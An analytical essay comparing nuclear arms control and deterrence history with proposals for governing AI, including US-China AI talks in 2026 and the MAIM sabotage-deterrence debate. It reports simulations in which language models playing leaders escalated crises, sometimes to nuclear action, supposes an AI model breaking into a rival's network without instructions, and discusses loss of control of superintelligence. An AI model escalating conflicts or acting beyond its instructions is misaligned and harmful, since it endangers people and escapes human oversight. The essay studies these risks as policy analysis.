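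The final step in the nuclear procedure, referral to the Security Council, is the hardest to apply to AI. According to the Arms Control Association, the five recognised nuclear powers accept safeguards only on civilian facilities that they volunteer, and they can withdraw material later. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports the agency's conclusion that the material under safeguards in those five countries remained in peaceful use or had been withdrawn as the agreements allow. The United States and China are both among the five, and if an AI agency caught either of them cheating, that country could veto any action by the Council. American and Russian missile inspectors had no higher authority to report to, and the sanction for cheating was that the other side could leave the treaty. The United States did so in 2019, after concluding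 that Russia had tested the banned missile.

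## Why did rival states limit nuclear arms, and do those reasons apply to AI?

The threat to leave a treaty deters cheating only if the other side wants the treaty to last. Inspections let each rival see what the other is doing, but neither will admit inspectors or stay within a limit unless it expects to be better off with the agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to reach such an agreement in 1946, but they reached one in 1968 and several more from 1972. Anyone drafting an AI treaty needs to know what changed after 1946.

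### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the American Secretary of State asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out how an international body could control atomic energy. Acheson's committee gave the detailed work to a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power authority. The board's most influential member was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, published in March, rejected a simple ban policed by inspectors. The consultants argued that countries with their own uranium mines and enrichment plants would always be close to a bomb, and that inspectors would have to prove that a plant which looked legal had an illegal purpose. They also doubted that good scientists would take a job that consisted only of policing.

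The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium deposits and run every plant able to make bomb material. Countries could still do safer work under licence, such as medical research with isotopes. Inspection would become much simpler, because any national enrichment plant would break the rules, whatever its purpose. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its soil, other countries would know at once and have time to respond before it could build a bomb.

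President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch changed it. He told the United Nations on 14 June 1946 that violators must be certain to face punishment, and that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto that punishment. Acheson and Lilienthal had left punishment out of their version. Punishing a great power would mean war whatever the treaty said, and Acheson thought a punishment clause would only drive the Soviet Union away.

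The order of the steps mattered as much as the penalties. Governments would first sign the treaty, set up the Authority and open their territory to a survey of raw materials, and the Authority would then take over mines and plants. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over the rest of its knowledge only once the controls and punishments were working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order five days later. States would ban the bomb, destroy existing stocks within three months and work out the controls afterwards, with the veto intact.

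Each side proposed a sequence of steps that put the early risk on the other. Under Baruch's plan, foreigners would have surveyed Soviet mines and industry, and perhaps discovered Stalin's secret bomb programme, while only the United States had the weapon. The Soviet Union also expected its opponents to outvote it in whatever body ran the system. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its bombs in exchange for a promise. The UN commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

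Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) attributes the failure to growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy, and political manoeuvring inside the United States, according to Hatz. Zaidi and Dafoe still regard the years from 1944 to 1951 as an unusual opportunity, when statesmen took seriously ideas that would normally seem naive. It is hard to say how great the opportunity was. In August 1945, before any American offer, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, so he would probably have refused Acheson and Lilienthal's version as well. If so, the plan failed less because of Baruch's drafting than because only the United States had the bomb.

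An AI treaty would raise the same problem of who goes first. The country that was behind would have to show inspectors its data centres while the leader still held better models, and the leader would have to stop training before it knew whether the inspections worked. But neither country has a monopoly on AI today, unlike the United States with nuclear weapons in 1946, so the two could take matched steps. For example, each could register a tenth of its chips at a time, and stop if the other stopped.

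### The bargains that held

By the mid-1960s each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how American policy followed the balance of forces. While the United States was far ahead, it built more weapons to secure its advantage. As the gap closed, it relied first on its ability to retaliate, and then on the assumption that neither side could win. Finally, it turned to arms control to remove the weapons that made this balance unstable.

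According to Hatz's summary, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, argued in 2025 that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in keeping nuclear weapons from spreading further. Moscow feared a West German bomb above all, and Washington did not want an ally's arsenal to drag it into a nuclear war.

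The states that gave up the bomb under the treaty needed reasons of their own. Besides help with peaceful technology and the promise of disarmament, they obtained a conference every five years to review the treaty, and an initial term of 25 years, after which they would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent. Many of them, such as West Germany and Japan, also had an American promise of protection, which made a bomb of their own less necessary. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty is not the only reason, since American pressure stopped the programmes of Taiwan and South Korea, and building a bomb is expensive.

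Between themselves, the superpowers limited weapons in a series of agreements that ran from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, to New START.

| Agreement | Main limits on each side | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | 200 interceptors at two sites, reduced in 1974 to 100 at one | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | No new launchers for long-range land-based missiles, and a ceiling on those in submarines | Expired in 1977 |
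| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 | Never ratified; the United States stopped observing it in 1986 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Expired in February 2026 |

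Both sides limited missile defences, even though defences kill nobody, because a country that could shoot down whatever missiles its rival had left after an attack might be tempted to strike first. The rival would also build more missiles to make sure that some got through. By giving up most of their defences, both sides accepted that they would remain vulnerable, and extra missiles became less useful.

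The negotiators of 1972 limited launchers because satellites could count them. Missile silos are large and take many months to dig. Both governments promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. But satellites can't see how many warheads a missile carries, and the Interim Agreement did not limit that number. Both sides went on fitting several warheads to each missile, so the arsenals grew while the number of launchers did not. The two governments could not limit warheads until they were willing to let inspectors in.

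The agreements also cost the civilian economy almost nothing. Long-range missiles have few peaceful uses apart from launching satellites, and the treaties did not restrict space rockets or nuclear power stations. No industry outside the arms business lost a product, and both governments could hope to save money.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman add in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an agreement needs enough monitoring to catch cheating, but the same monitoring may show a rival how to attack or overtake the state being monitored. If no level of monitoring is both sufficient and safe, rivals keep arming even though both would prefer a deal. Counting silos from orbit was both sufficient and safe, since a count reveals little about how a missile works, but Baruch's survey of Soviet industry was not.

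### Would the conditions hold for AI?

Mutual vulnerability persuaded the superpowers to limit nuclear arms because each knew the other would retaliate if it attacked. For AI, the equivalent would be for both rival governments to believe that an uncontrolled superintelligence would ruin everyone, including the country that built it. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues consider a broad agreement unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability means for AI and what they would gain from restraint.

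The more a government thinks it could gain by winning the race, the more it must fear catastrophe before it will keep to a halt. Suppose it values a mutual halt at zero, victory at +1, and catastrophe at −10. If its rival has halted and it races in secret, its expected payoff is (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, where *p* is the chance that its own project ends in catastrophe. That is positive whenever *p* is below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. A government that puts the chance at 2 per cent therefore has a reason to cheat, while one that puts it at 30 per cent does not, although it might still race if it thought its rival was racing. By the late 1960s a first strike was almost certain to end in ruin, and no serious official in Moscow or Washington believed otherwise. Estimates of the danger from AI differ so widely that two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether the chance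 of catastrophe is above or below 9 per cent.

A detailed draft treaty makes the other conditions easier to judge. Scher and colleagues' 2025 draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like today's methods. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a facility open to monitoring. People could keep using existing models.

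Those thresholds are very low. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 29,000 chip-days, so 290 H100s could finish it in 100 days. Reaching California's threshold in the same time would take a hundred times as many chips. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because better algorithms would soon undermine a higher one. The superpowers had the same problem after 1972, when they counted launchers but the danger increasingly came from the warheads. But a low limit also brings many more organisations under the treaty. Inspectors would have to find much smaller sites too, and although satellites can pick out a data centre with tens of thousands of chips, they can't pick out a room with twenty.

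Inspectors would also lack a way to measure how dangerous a model is. For the 1987 treaty, engineers could build a neutron detector to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz point out that research into the internal workings of AI models has not yet produced evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

The draft treaty differs most from the nuclear agreements in what civilians would lose. It lets people keep the AI they already use, but it stops companies from training the better models that their investments depend on. Supporters answer that a product likely to kill its users has no value to lose. That is a fair reply if they are right about the danger, but a government that doubts the danger will see only the economic loss. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that when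 President Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI with China at a November 2026 briefing, he also said he would keep pushing for data centres in the United States. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

Narrower limits would cost much less. A promise to keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons would take nothing from consumers, and it would protect both countries from a disaster they already fear. But neither country could use satellites to check that the other was keeping the promise, because satellites can't see what software runs inside a command bunker. A limit on large data centres would be fairly easy to check but very expensive. Nobody has yet proposed a limit on AI that is as easy to check and as inexpensive as a limit on missile silos.

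The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a different kind of model because it rested on an exchange between unequal states. Cullen O'Keefe has proposed an AI version called "Chips for Peace", after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. As Hatz describes it, members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and together withhold essential inputs such as advanced chips from countries that stayed out. AI may be easier to share than reactors were, since a company can serve a model to another country over the internet. But the company can also cut off the service quickly, so a country that had given up its own programme in exchange for access would want a firmer guarantee. Critics could also object, as they have to the nuclear treaty, that the scheme would permanently divide the world into those who have the technology and those who receive it.

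A common objection to any AI treaty is that AI develops faster than states can negotiate. The SALT talks took two and a half years to produce the agreements of 1972, and AI can change a great deal in that time. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks people overstate this problem. It argues that the speed that matters for reducing the risk of war is how fast armed forces can absorb AI into their training and routines, which is slow enough for an agreement to stay relevant for years. This argument is convincing for weapons in service, but it doesn't help the case for a treaty on training AI models, because a company can release a new model to the public within months of finishing it.

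### What the end of New START implies

Every agreement in the table has ended, and since February 2026 no treaty has limited how many long-range nuclear weapons the United States and Russia may deploy. According to Perry World House, the two main obstacles to extending New START were Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern that the permitted arsenal might be too small now that China was building up its own. In May 2026, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference became the third in a row to close without an agreed document, although its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. That treaty remains in force and still binds its members.

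China has long refused to join Russia and the United States in reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. In 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States had more than 5,000 each. When Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the text set no date for the dialogue and did not mention talks on reductions. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

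The sentence comes from a 1985 statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits it with helping create the conditions for the treaties of 1987 and 1991. So such statements can matter, but in 1985 negotiators were already meeting in Geneva to discuss numerical proposals.

New START's limits held for most of its life, so its end does not show that arms control was useless. The two sides did stop on-site inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused in August 2022 to let them resume, and stopped exchanging data when it suspended the treaty in February 2023. But a treaty of this kind lasts only as long as the interests behind it, and those changed when a third power, not covered by the treaty, grew. People who hold up nuclear governance as a model for AI should specify that they mean the period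 from about 1972 to 2010. Perry World House doubts that the old superpower model can be adapted even for nuclear weapons, now that there are three rivals.

AI is like the Cold War nuclear rivalry in that two countries are well ahead of the rest and most advanced chips come from a few suppliers. It also looks like today's nuclear situation, because a freeze would favour whoever is ahead when it begins. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, says that China is probably many years behind in making AI chips. If China applied its nuclear reasoning to AI, it would refuse any cap until it had caught up, as the Soviet Union did before 1972.

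### Hotlines, ships and locks

Rivals who can't agree on limits may still agree on how to avoid an accident. Confidence-building measures make each side's conduct easier to understand without reducing what either may own. The best known is the direct line between Washington and Moscow, which followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when a long message from Nikita Khrushchev took around half a day to reach President Kennedy and be translated. The two governments signed a memorandum setting up the line in June 1963, with an annex specifying the cable route and the equipment at each end. It carried typed text because leaders might misunderstand each other by voice. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft heading towards the fighting were going to help a damaged US ship.

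The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely and sometimes collided. The agreement required captains to keep clear, signal their intentions, and not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints in private. Dangerous encounters became less frequent, and the meetings continued even when relations between the governments were at their worst. Both navies benefited immediately, and a captain could tell whether the other side was following the rules.

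Helping a rival make its weapons safer is harder. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied cases in which the United States did or did not share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Hatz reports that Ding found the outcome depends on how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other. Documents aren't enough to pass on a complex system, so engineers from both sides have to work together closely, and each side risks exposing its own secrets.

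A permissive action link is an electronic lock that keeps a warhead from working without a code. In 1962 American officials described the idea publicly, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would copy it. They could do this because the idea alone revealed no secrets. When China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused, fearing that the details would reveal too much about American warheads.

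### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held a first dialogue on AI during their latest round of trade consultations, according to an announcement by China's commerce ministry on 24 September 2026 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Trump then received Xi at the White House, and each government published its own account of the meeting. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes both. The American account included a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese account stated that the countries "can continue" their dialogue and that AI must stay under human control. The quoted Chinese passages include neither a date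 for the next exchange nor a channel for reporting incidents.

Lonergan points out that these arrangements do not limit either country's AI and include no way to verify or enforce them, so they are confidence-building measures rather than arms control. As such, they are a reasonable but thin start. The 1963 memorandum specified who would install which equipment and where, while the public description of the AI channel is a phrase in a fact sheet. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent still spoke on 10 November of an agreement to establish the channel, but the article does not report that it was working.

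The two governments would also have to decide what counts as an incident. Both navies can see when two ships have collided, but an AI incident may be harder to recognise. If an American model broke into a Chinese network without instructions, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government, and a prompt message could prevent a dangerous response. The company would first have to notice the break-in, tell Washington quickly, and let Washington admit it to a rival. Beijing would then have to believe the message, even though a government that had ordered the attack would send the same one. Existing lines between the two governments have not always worked. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

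It is not clear whether the exchange promised for November took place. Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. The presidents did discuss AI there on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* adds that the Chinese account promised more cooperation. But these reports describe a conversation between leaders, not a session where officials compared tests. The "joint guardrails" Trump announced the next day had no published content or timetable.

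Ding's finding suggests that general principles of testing could be the first part of this agenda to move forward, since officials can exchange them on paper, as they once did the idea of a lock. Testing a particular model for its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons is much more like sharing the lock's design, because the tests contain dangerous knowledge and the results expose the model's weaknesses. That takes trust, but three days before the summit the US Commerce Department had tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

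The most specific commitment reported from the Shenzhen talks was to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to this, but VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, notes that no written statement released after the talks included it. Xi's published remark that AI should always remain under human control is compatible with Bessent's account but does not mention armed forces. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi reached a narrower agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included it in its published account of their meeting.

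An understanding can have effects without being a treaty. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons through public announcements, without a signed agreement, but each said exactly which weapons he would remove. Bessent, by contrast, described the 2026 understanding in several ways in one interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. At one point he said it covered "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another that it meant "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would restrict a missile-defence battery that fires on its own, while the second would allow almost everything short of a machine starting a war.

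There are good reasons to want the stricter version. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments by Rivera and colleagues (2024), who had five language models play national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated the conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action. These were simulations, and the models are now old, though a later study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour, which better reasoning did not prevent.

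Bessent said that the understanding has "nothing to do with competition", but that can be true only if the promise is loose. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its opponents. Requiring officers to study each recommendation before approving it would take away some of that speed, and each side would need to know that the other was accepting the same delay. Without such a rule, Liao expects commanders under the pressure of war to rely on AI recommendations, and an officer who approved every one in a few seconds would still count as human involvement.

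## Could threats of sabotage keep states from racing to superintelligence?

A government that cannot get its rival to agree to limit AI could try to force a limit by threatening to sabotage the rival's most dangerous projects. Supporters of this idea compare it to nuclear deterrence, which helped prevent war between the superpowers even before they had treaties. But the two threats work differently, and the history of attacks on nuclear programmes is at least as relevant as the history of deterrence.

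### Mutual assured destruction

Two countries are in a state of mutual assured destruction when each could destroy the other even after absorbing a surprise attack, so neither gains by striking first. The United States divided its weapons among bombers, missiles in concrete silos and submarines so that no enemy could destroy them all at once. In the 1960s, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted the forces that survived a Soviet attack to be able to kill between a fifth and a third of the Soviet population and destroy at least half of Soviet industry. The Soviet Union built forces that could do similar damage to the United States.

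In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence stable. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming, and the victim knows who launched it. The victim's own weapons will survive the attack and get through the attacker's defenses. The weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides know all of this.

Deterrence lasted even when some of these conditions were shaky. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to judge for himself that it was a false alarm. It helped that a real attack would soon have shown up on radar as well.

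### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call their version of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. They assume that a state with sole control of superintelligence could overpower every other state, perhaps even by disabling their nuclear arsenals, and that a state that lost control of the system would endanger everyone. They argue that other powers would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that no state would openly bid for dominance knowing this. They think the major powers are already more or less in this position, and that governments should make it more stable.

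Each state would watch its rival's leading AI projects, at first mainly by spying. The main trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers and each generation designs the next. Hendrycks has given the example of thousands of AI systems doing such research. Ordinary uses of AI, and research in which AI only assists people, would not be grounds for sabotage.

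The response would escalate in steps. It would begin with espionage and move to covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers spoil a training run. Next would come open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then physical attacks on the buildings, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. A state that starts with the milder steps gives its rival a chance to back down and learns whether those steps work.

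Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to keep this from turning into a war by explaining the steps in advance and discussing which projects they would find intolerable. They also want companies to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and states to avoid hardening their AI projects against sabotage in ways that rivals could take for preparations to race. Inspections could eventually supplement the spying.

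The advice against hardening is difficult to reconcile with another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which, as Hatz describes it, is to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, partly by securing model weights. A laboratory would have to be vulnerable to sabotage by Chinese intelligence but secure against theft by a criminal gang. That might be possible, since an intelligence service has far more resources, but thieves could also use whatever weaknesses the laboratory leaves open.

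### Stopping a project is different from answering an attack

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment, since the prospect of retaliation is supposed to stop a state from attacking. MAIM relies mostly on the threat of denial, meaning that the forbidden project will fail. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They describe mutual assured destruction as retaliation and MAIM as pre-emption, and compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. In international law and strategy, pre-emption usually means striking an enemy who is about to attack, while a preventive strike removes a danger that may arise later. Attacking a data centre where a dangerous AI system is still in training would be closer to prevention.

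A country that shows restraint in a nuclear standoff gives up almost nothing, because it keeps its weapons, cities and economy. Under MAIM, a country that gives in must stop the project it wanted. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that stopping is about as bad for the country as being sabotaged, since it loses the programme either way. It might as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails.

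Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threats would still be useful against a state determined to race, because they would push it towards less risky methods, make it spend money on protection, and reveal its intentions if it chose to fortify its data centres instead of negotiating. The last reason is the weakest, because a government might fortify its data centres only because another country had threatened to bomb them. This is the security dilemma again, and the scheme could produce the evidence of hostility that would justify the next attack.

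### What earlier strikes delayed

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it had started up. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid closed off one route to a bomb but also led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. The new route was slower and harder, yet ten years later Iraq was close to a bomb. Inspectors missed this work until after the Gulf War.

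Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010 by making them spin at the wrong speeds. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts this at only 11 per cent of the centrifuges the worm could have affected. Officials in the Obama administration estimated that it delayed the programme by 18 months to two years. Many outside experts thought this estimate was too high, because Iran replaced the machines within months and kept enriching uranium.

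Estimates of the delay from the June 2025 strikes on Iran varied even more. An early American military intelligence assessment, which leaked within days, put it at a few months. The Pentagon later said it was probably closer to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching again within months. Iran stopped cooperating with the inspectors, who could no longer account for more than 400 kilograms of its highly enriched uranium. So even after bombing known buildings, the attackers could not be sure what they had achieved, and they had less information about Iran's program than before.

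Some strikes have been more effective. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and as far as anyone knows Syria never rebuilt it. But Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China in the early 1960s is a closer parallel, because it was a large country on the way to its first bomb. The Kennedy administration considered preventive action and sounded out Moscow about it. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested a bomb the next month.

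A delay might matter more in AI than it did in Iraq or Iran. Destroyed chips take time to replace, and two years is a long time when a rival may be only months behind. But developers keep copies of their models, and Abecassis points out that a company could resume training from the last version saved before the sabotage. To make a project start over, an attacker would have to find the copies as well as the chips.

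### When would a state strike?

A government considering a strike on a rival's AI project would weigh the expected loss the strike would prevent against the harm from retaliation. Let *p* be the chance that the project ends in disaster for that government, *q* the chance that a strike would prevent the disaster, *L* the loss from the disaster, and *C* the harm from retaliation. The government strikes if *q* × *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, which means *p* must exceed *C* ÷ (*q* × *L*). If *L* is 100, *C* is 20, and a strike works half the time, the threshold is 20 ÷ 50, or 40 per cent.

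The table compares this strike with other actions. The numbers are invented, but they show why a government might begin with a cyberattack that will probably fail.

| Action | Chance it works | Cost of retaliation | Chance of disaster that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert cyberattack | 10% | 2 | Above 20% |
| Missile strike | 50% | 20 | Above 40% |
| Missile strike on a hardened site | 30% | 20 | Above 67% |
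| Missile strike likely to bring nuclear retaliation | 50% | 60 | None |

Suppose the true chance of disaster is 25 per cent, but an intercepted message leads the government to put it at 45. It expects a net gain of 2.5 from a missile strike (half of 45, minus 20) and goes ahead, although the true chance implies an expected loss of 7.5. The rival, which had put the chance at 25 per cent and assumed that others agreed, regards the strike as unprovoked and retaliates. Both governments acted sensibly on what they believed, but they are now at war because of an error of 20 percentage points. If instead the true chance is 60 per cent and the government thinks it is 35, it holds back when a strike would have been worthwhile.

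Repeated assessments make a false alarm more likely, and a government that strikes on its most alarming estimate will eventually act on one. Suppose the government's estimates scatter around the true 25 per cent in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. Any single estimate then has about a 16 per cent chance of being above 40, and the chance that at least one of five independent estimates will be that high is about 58 per cent. Real estimates would share sources and errors, so the actual chance would be lower.

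Hardening a data centre can provoke an attack before the work is finished. A government that puts the chance of disaster at 50 per cent has a reason to launch missiles while its rival's data centre is exposed, but not after the rival has moved its chips into a bunker. This is the best reason for the advice against hardening, but it also shows how fragile the arrangement is, because any company that improves its security for ordinary reasons leaves the rival less time to attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which on the whole considers deterrence promising, warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

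The calculation also treats a strike as either preventing the disaster or failing, but most strikes only delay it. If the government fears being dominated, a delay may be enough, because it can use the time to catch up. If it fears that someone will lose control of a superintelligence, catching up does not help, and the government would have to stop its own project too.

### What the critics say

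Abecassis doubts that states could agree on a trigger for sabotage, as do Wildeford and Delaney, because AI takes over research gradually and a developer can always go a little further without giving its rival a clear moment to act. Abecassis adds that a fully automated research programme might produce superintelligence too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have that step taking months to years. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on the United States could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive an attack would have to be.

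The cyberattack example is less helpful than it seems because everybody would notice a blackout, even if nobody knows how large one would have to be to provoke the United States. A company that automated the last tenth of its research might look much the same from outside as it had the month before. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold argues that poor information about rival projects, combined with sudden jumps in AI capabilities, would make this kind of deterrence unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja agree about the danger but say the race itself creates it, whether or not anyone adopts their proposals.

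Proponents of sabotage threats expect them to persuade states to accept inspectors, who would then supply better information. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because a state needs the information before it can make a believable threat. It could threaten targets unrelated to AI to get inspectors in, but that would be blackmail, which governments tend to resist. Still, states have accepted inspection for reasons other than fear of attack. Sanctions brought Iran to its 2015 agreement, for example, and the United States and China could agree to give each other access.

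A rival might also hide its project, put it underground or spread the training across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, that spies can get into most laboratories, and that protecting all of this would take much time and effort and make the developer less competitive. That seems right about the largest projects, but it becomes less true as better algorithms let a smaller, less conspicuous cluster do the same work.

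Abecassis has watched tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides usually continued, but more slowly, and he has not yet seen even physical attacks stop AI development. He admits the sample is small, and players in a game do not lose real data centres. By the standards of *Superintelligence Strategy*, a long slowdown could count as a success, but only if the sabotage stayed limited.

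The critics' gravest concern is escalation to nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If China believed that, it might not dare to sabotage an American project, and MAIM would fail because ordinary nuclear deterrence had prevented the sabotage. If China attacked anyway, each escalation would raise the risk of a war that neither side wanted. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth recalls that the strategist Thomas Schelling compared this kind of bargaining to two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. Neither can credibly threaten to start a fire that would kill them both, but either can act in ways that make one more likely.

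Hendrycks and Khoja say that such critics are really objecting to the race to superintelligence. They argue that a state that expects a rival to dominate it will consider sabotage whatever anyone recommends, and they think it is safer for states to explain their steps and keep communication open than to improvise. They are probably right that the temptation would exist anyway. But they also want governments to regard a bid for superintelligence as something like an act of war, and to become more willing to accept attacks on one. If they persuaded governments of this, more governments might be prepared to strike, including some that had misjudged the danger.

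The forum post *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* goes further and argues that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. This can't be literally true of a game with finitely many players and choices, because John Nash proved that every such game has at least one equilibrium if players can choose at random. The argument makes more sense as a claim that the equilibrium need not be peaceful. If the prize for winning is large enough, one side may keep racing while the other keeps attacking.

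In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely threats of sabotage are to work. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months and, if they do, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance of success. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. That outcome is about two-thirds as likely as success, and in it one nuclear power has damaged another's most valuable industry. These are one analyst's guesses, and Delaney notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to hit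 back hard.

### Surviving a rival's success

Other proposals would discourage attacks on AI projects instead of making the projects easier to attack. Hatz reports that Seth Baum and colleagues suggested in 2022 that states could threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacked their essential AI infrastructure. This is closer to nuclear deterrence than MAIM is, because states would threaten to punish an attack after it happens. Wildeford and Delaney describe a more aggressive version, in which the United States would harden its projects, conceal their progress and promise massive retaliation. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM without agreed triggers.

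Two of the RAND researchers who criticised MAIM in 2025 have since worked on alternatives. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the measures that steadied the Cold War rivalry and proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, with the aim of discouraging conflict without interrupting American progress. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances instead of threatening preventive war.

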